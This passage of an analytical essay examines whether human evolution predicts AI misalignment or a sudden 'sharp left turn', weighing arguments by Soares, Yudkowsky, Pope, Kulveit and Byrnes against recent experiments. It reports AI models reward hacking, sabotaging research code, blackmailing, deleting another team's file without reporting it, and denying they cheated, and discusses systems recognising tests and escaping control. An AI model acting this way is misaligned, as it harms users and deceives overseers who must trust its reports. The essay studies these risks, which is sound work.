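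In a long comment under the post, a reader accepts most of his biology but rejects the conclusion. Soot changed the favoured colour because it changed which moths survived, so survival and reproduction are closer to the target than any colour is. Targets also shift in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A tactic that beats weak Go programs stops earning rewards once the opponents can counter it. Humans also need not have acquired new desires to act in new ways. Old motives such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death led people to eradicate smallpox through completely new actions.

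In reply, Sotala accepted that a goal may have unintended consequences when the setting changes enough, but he rejected the claim that evolution gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal beyond recognition. The commenter answered that the argument needed only the point Sotala had accepted. That point is enough to show that inner misalignment can happen, but it does not establish the probability claim "vanishingly unlikely".

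### Whether humans count as a failure

Another objection is that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard. There are about eight billion humans and fewer than a million other great apes. If fitness means the number of copies of human genes, intelligence raised it enormously. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, argues that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever keeps existing, and that humanity has a decent chance of existing for a very long time and spreading through the galaxies.

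Critics in the comments reply that natural selection works on relative success within a population. A gene that helps its carriers at everyone else's expense can spread even while it drives the species to extinction. Expansion is also not good evidence of shared goals, because survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not be very reassured to learn that its AI was very good at surviving.

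In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers to imagine giving up their enjoyment of scenery and art in exchange for a mental module that serves their genes more efficiently. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. He also suspects that parents would still love their children if the children no longer had genomes. From this he draws the modest claim that people regularly trade fitness against other things. He also makes a stronger claim, which he grants is more open to argument, that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

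Population figures are consistent with the modest claim, but they count against any suggestion that the mismatch has already been a disaster for human genes. The stronger claim depends on what happens when an AI has far more power over its surroundings than humans have had so far. Soares also concedes that evolution can't want anything. AI developers, by contrast, can test for the goals they intend.

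### Dogs as a closer comparison

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does in that a breeder chooses which behaviour to reward and controls the setting, much as a developer chooses the training data and the reward. Over thousands of years, people bred wolves into dogs. Most dogs rarely attack unprovoked, and the exceptions come largely from breeds that people selected for aggression. Gradient descent is faster than breeding, because a breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear. A language model can also represent an idea such as "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains.

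The comparison with dogs is limited, however, because dogs live in much the same conditions they were bred for and have much the same powers. The worry about AI concerns a system that gains options it never had in training, including escape from human control. Testers can't easily stage that situation, because a capable system may recognise the test. It is also unclear what a dog would do if it were vastly more intelligent. It might prefer to replace its owners with ones that suited it better, such as owners who never left the house.

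A careful breeder would increase the animals' intelligence a little at a time, check their behaviour at each stage and stop if it got worse. Whether developers could do the same with AI depends on whether faults show up early enough to correct. Evidence from dog breeding and human evolution can't settle this, because it is a question about trained networks.

### Evidence from trained models

Barnett and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables instead of such evidence. They write that nothing can currently refute a theory that makes predictions only about a future superintelligence. The book's online material does list misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, so it supports the theory that AIs have human-like drives better than the theory that they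 have alien ones.

That answer is only partly convincing, since developers don't want blackmail from their models whether it is human or alien. A reader's comment on the essay also points out that some failures may need abilities that current models lack, so their absence now proves little. This is a fair defence of arguing from theory, but if good behaviour by current models hardly counts against the theory, their bad behaviour can't count heavily in its favour.

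Experiments can test the narrower claim that training instils tendencies nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it by reinforcement on real tasks where the cheats worked. As expected, the model learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests and tried to sabotage research code, although the training had rewarded neither. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely went away. An August 2026 Anthropic study again found that learned cheating spread to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*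 (2026).

The score rewarded the cheating in MacDiarmid's experiment, so the fault lay in the base objective and the cheating is not itself inner misalignment. The sabotage is more relevant to the argument from evolution, because training produced it without rewarding it. As in the maze, the effect of the instruction shows that the same rewarded behaviour can go with quite different behaviour elsewhere. The instruction also gave the researchers a way to influence which other behaviour they got, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the results of training are practically impossible to predict. None of this shows whether the model was a mesa-optimizer. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the cheats, the experiment also provides little evidence about how often such a spread happens by accident.

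The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ widely even within one company.

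A spread this wide shows that current training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. It doesn't show why the rates differ, because the models differ in many ways at once. A model's rate of cheating also doesn't identify its goal. The agent that deleted the file may have been pursuing a high score, or it may have failed to check who was using the file. A model with a low rate may care about doing the job properly, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of shortcut that testers look for.

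The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it was trying to do.

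## Human evolution as a model for sudden gains in AI ability

Human evolution also appears in arguments about how suddenly AI will improve. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend quickly to new domains while its alignment, the fit between its aims and its developers' intentions, does not. He guesses that some team will train an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that could therefore threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It probably wouldn't need special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill in rocket engineering.

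Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument the same year in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In his timeline, humans took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, but broke with genetic fitness only later, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived too quickly for selection to respond. He infers that an AI could behave as intended for most of its rise, and that many of the conditions its safety depended on could then fail together.

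*Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the scenario as a leap in abilities together with a failure of alignment. These are separate predictions, because an AI could improve suddenly and keep its aims, or its aims could drift while its abilities grew slowly.

Soares illustrates the leap in ability with airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, in which humans with machines far outdo every other animal. His argument doesn't require an AI to redesign itself, since humans outstrip chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. To explain why alignment would fail, he argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, but that nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers intended.

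### A jump on a gentle slope

Dawkins's argument that lineages climb Mount Improbable by small steps is about how inherited designs get built. It doesn't rule out a leap in abilities, because abilities can grow without genetic change, as they did when people learned to build aeroplanes. Small changes in a brain may also have large effects on what its owner can do, as Fodor suspected.

A simple model shows one way this could happen. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of what its parents knew and adds one unit of new knowledge. The total settles at 1/(1 − *f*) units. If children keep half of what their parents knew, it settles at 2 units. If they keep 90%, it settles at 10, and if they keep 99%, it settles at 100. If they keep everything, the total grows by one unit every generation without limit. A slightly better memory or clearer language might raise *f* only a little, but when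 *f* is already close to 1, a small increase can multiply the total.

### Pope's explanation of the human case

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the sudden gain in human ability by a bottleneck of this kind. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry anything forward, and selection changes those slightly in each generation.

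A brain that makes one learning update per second makes about 800 million updates in a 25-year generation, which is one step of selection. Culture let people pass on some of that learning. If they passed on only one update in 10,000, culture would still add about 80,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope assumes two updates a second and a 20-year generation, and concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The exact figure means little, because an update in a brain and a step of selection are different units, but culture would still be much faster even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

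On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and their abilities jumped when what they learned began to accumulate. In Dennett's terms, culture is a crane that greatly sped up the design process.

Pope argues that AI training has no such store of discarded learning. Most of the computing power goes into a single large run, in which gradient descent builds on every earlier step. Developers don't train a network for a billion steps, delete it, and make one small change to the design. They do start each new model from scratch, which wastes some earlier training, but each leading model also uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering their training would make little difference. Researchers have also tried nesting one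 learning process inside another. Pope cites a method that spent 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process, and a later study that got about the same performance with almost none of it.

He concludes that we can learn nothing from human evolution about how suddenly AI will improve. He compares using it this way to worrying that cars explode because one manufacturer, run by "insane space clowns", fitted landmines as hubcaps.

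Pope still sees two possible routes to very fast gains. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also seek out their own training data, for example by running a rapid cycle of biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

He also expects alignment to survive advances in capability. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. For instance, methods for training a model on human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and the amount of data. He has not tested this prediction, but he urges people to run the experiments. He is more worried about AIs that refine their own training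 data, because current models get their values mainly from data.

### Replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argues that nobody understands the human case well enough to dismiss it. Animals already had ways around the genetic bottleneck. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, so they seem suited to learning by imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that animals didn't evolve to do much more of it. The decisive change may have been something else, such as symbolic language, which could have appeared rather suddenly and made many other advances possible.

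Pope answered that the older channels were saturated. They gave each generation a fixed head start over what its genes alone would provide, whereas human culture can pass on an ever-growing amount. In the model above, the total settles in the first case and keeps growing in the second. This answers the point about beavers and monkeys well, but it doesn't explain what moved humans from the first case to the second, which Kulveit says nobody knows.

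His objection about AI is more damaging. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did not retain what a user had taught it when the user started a new conversation. Across millions of users, a lot of learning could be discarded this way. Much of what a model learns in a conversation is of no use elsewhere, so the discarded learning may be worth far less than its amount suggests. But Pope's comparison leaves it out entirely, because it covers only the computing power that developers use for training.

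The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also responded to Pope in 2023. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that Mowshowitz's response mostly answered specific points and offered few new positive arguments.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a story instead. An imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a learning brain and some inborn drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa as it was then, where they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraceptives and people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Ev corresponds to the programmers, and learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, which is a closer match than the one between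 natural selection and gradient descent.

The history is real, although Ev is fictional and her surprise is not evidence. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but people can now do far more with them. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. He thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass on ideas and neglects how they judge them. A mathematician can often sense that an idea is wrong long before anyone checks the proof, and that sense improves with practice.

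Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that no model then publicly available ran the whole loop to any significant degree. He expects a later advance to supply the missing parts, more gradually than in a single training run but perhaps within a couple of years. The AI would then keep discovering options that its developers had never tested it on.

Unlike Ev, developers can stay and watch. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) uses the term "optimization slack" for the room a learning process has before an outer process corrects it. Evolution allowed a huge amount of slack, because selection responds to what an organism learns in its lifetime only through how many offspring it has. A model has little slack if people grade its every answer, and a lot if it chooses its own training data. The idea is useful because developers can partly control slack, although nobody yet has a way to measure it. As a reader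 commented under the post, the idea won't settle the dispute, because Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that people would make good use of their chances to intervene.

There is also an argument that alignment should extend further than abilities do. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to inventions that nobody has made yet. Byrnes accepts this for an AI whose motivation is robust, but he is unsure whether the motivation would stay robust through repeated rounds of new ideas, and he leans towards pessimism.

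### AI research by AI in 2026

Pope's first route to fast gains can now be measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

We can't tell from a single success rate whether the agents improved steadily or in one leap. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention at least once, and that people still set the research priorities.

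*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a better view of the trend because it tested 20 models released since 2023. To measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it writes code, the study had each model only describe experiments, which a fixed coding agent then carried out. Each attempt at one of the eight research tasks had up to 40 hours on a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model counted as twice as efficient if it needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40.

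The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Neither of TasteVal's measures shows a jump. One curve bent upwards and then rose quickly and steadily, while the other measure showed no change. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found a similar bend earlier, with the best score rising almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The doubling time in TasteVal shortened by a factor of less than five, whereas Pope's figure for the change from biological to cultural evolution is a factor of 100,000.

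These results fit Pope's expectation of a less abrupt rise better than they fit a sharp left turn, but they come from a period when people were still doing much of the work, and Pope expects the bend when AI contributions overtake human ones. As *rTaste* (2026) points out, TasteVal gives the agent a problem instead of letting it choose one, so it leaves out that part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have quick feedback and results that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. They calculate that if the three-month doubling continued and applied to leading laboratories, one forecasting model's probability of runaway progress from better experimental judgement alone would rise from 51% to 88%.

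The figures are less informative about Byrnes's version. He compares AI research by AIs to early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which is not how people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons. His prediction is about a system that keeps learning without anyone redesigning it, and neither OpenAI's success rates nor TasteVal measures that kind of learning.

They also don't measure alignment. Some TasteVal tasks involve making models resist hostile prompts, but a high score on those tasks measures skill at alignment research, not the aims of the model doing the research. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for cheating and found none in the official submissions of four leading models. Those models were working on set problems while monitoring programs read their experiment descriptions. Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected models to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and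 that he would not find this reassuring.
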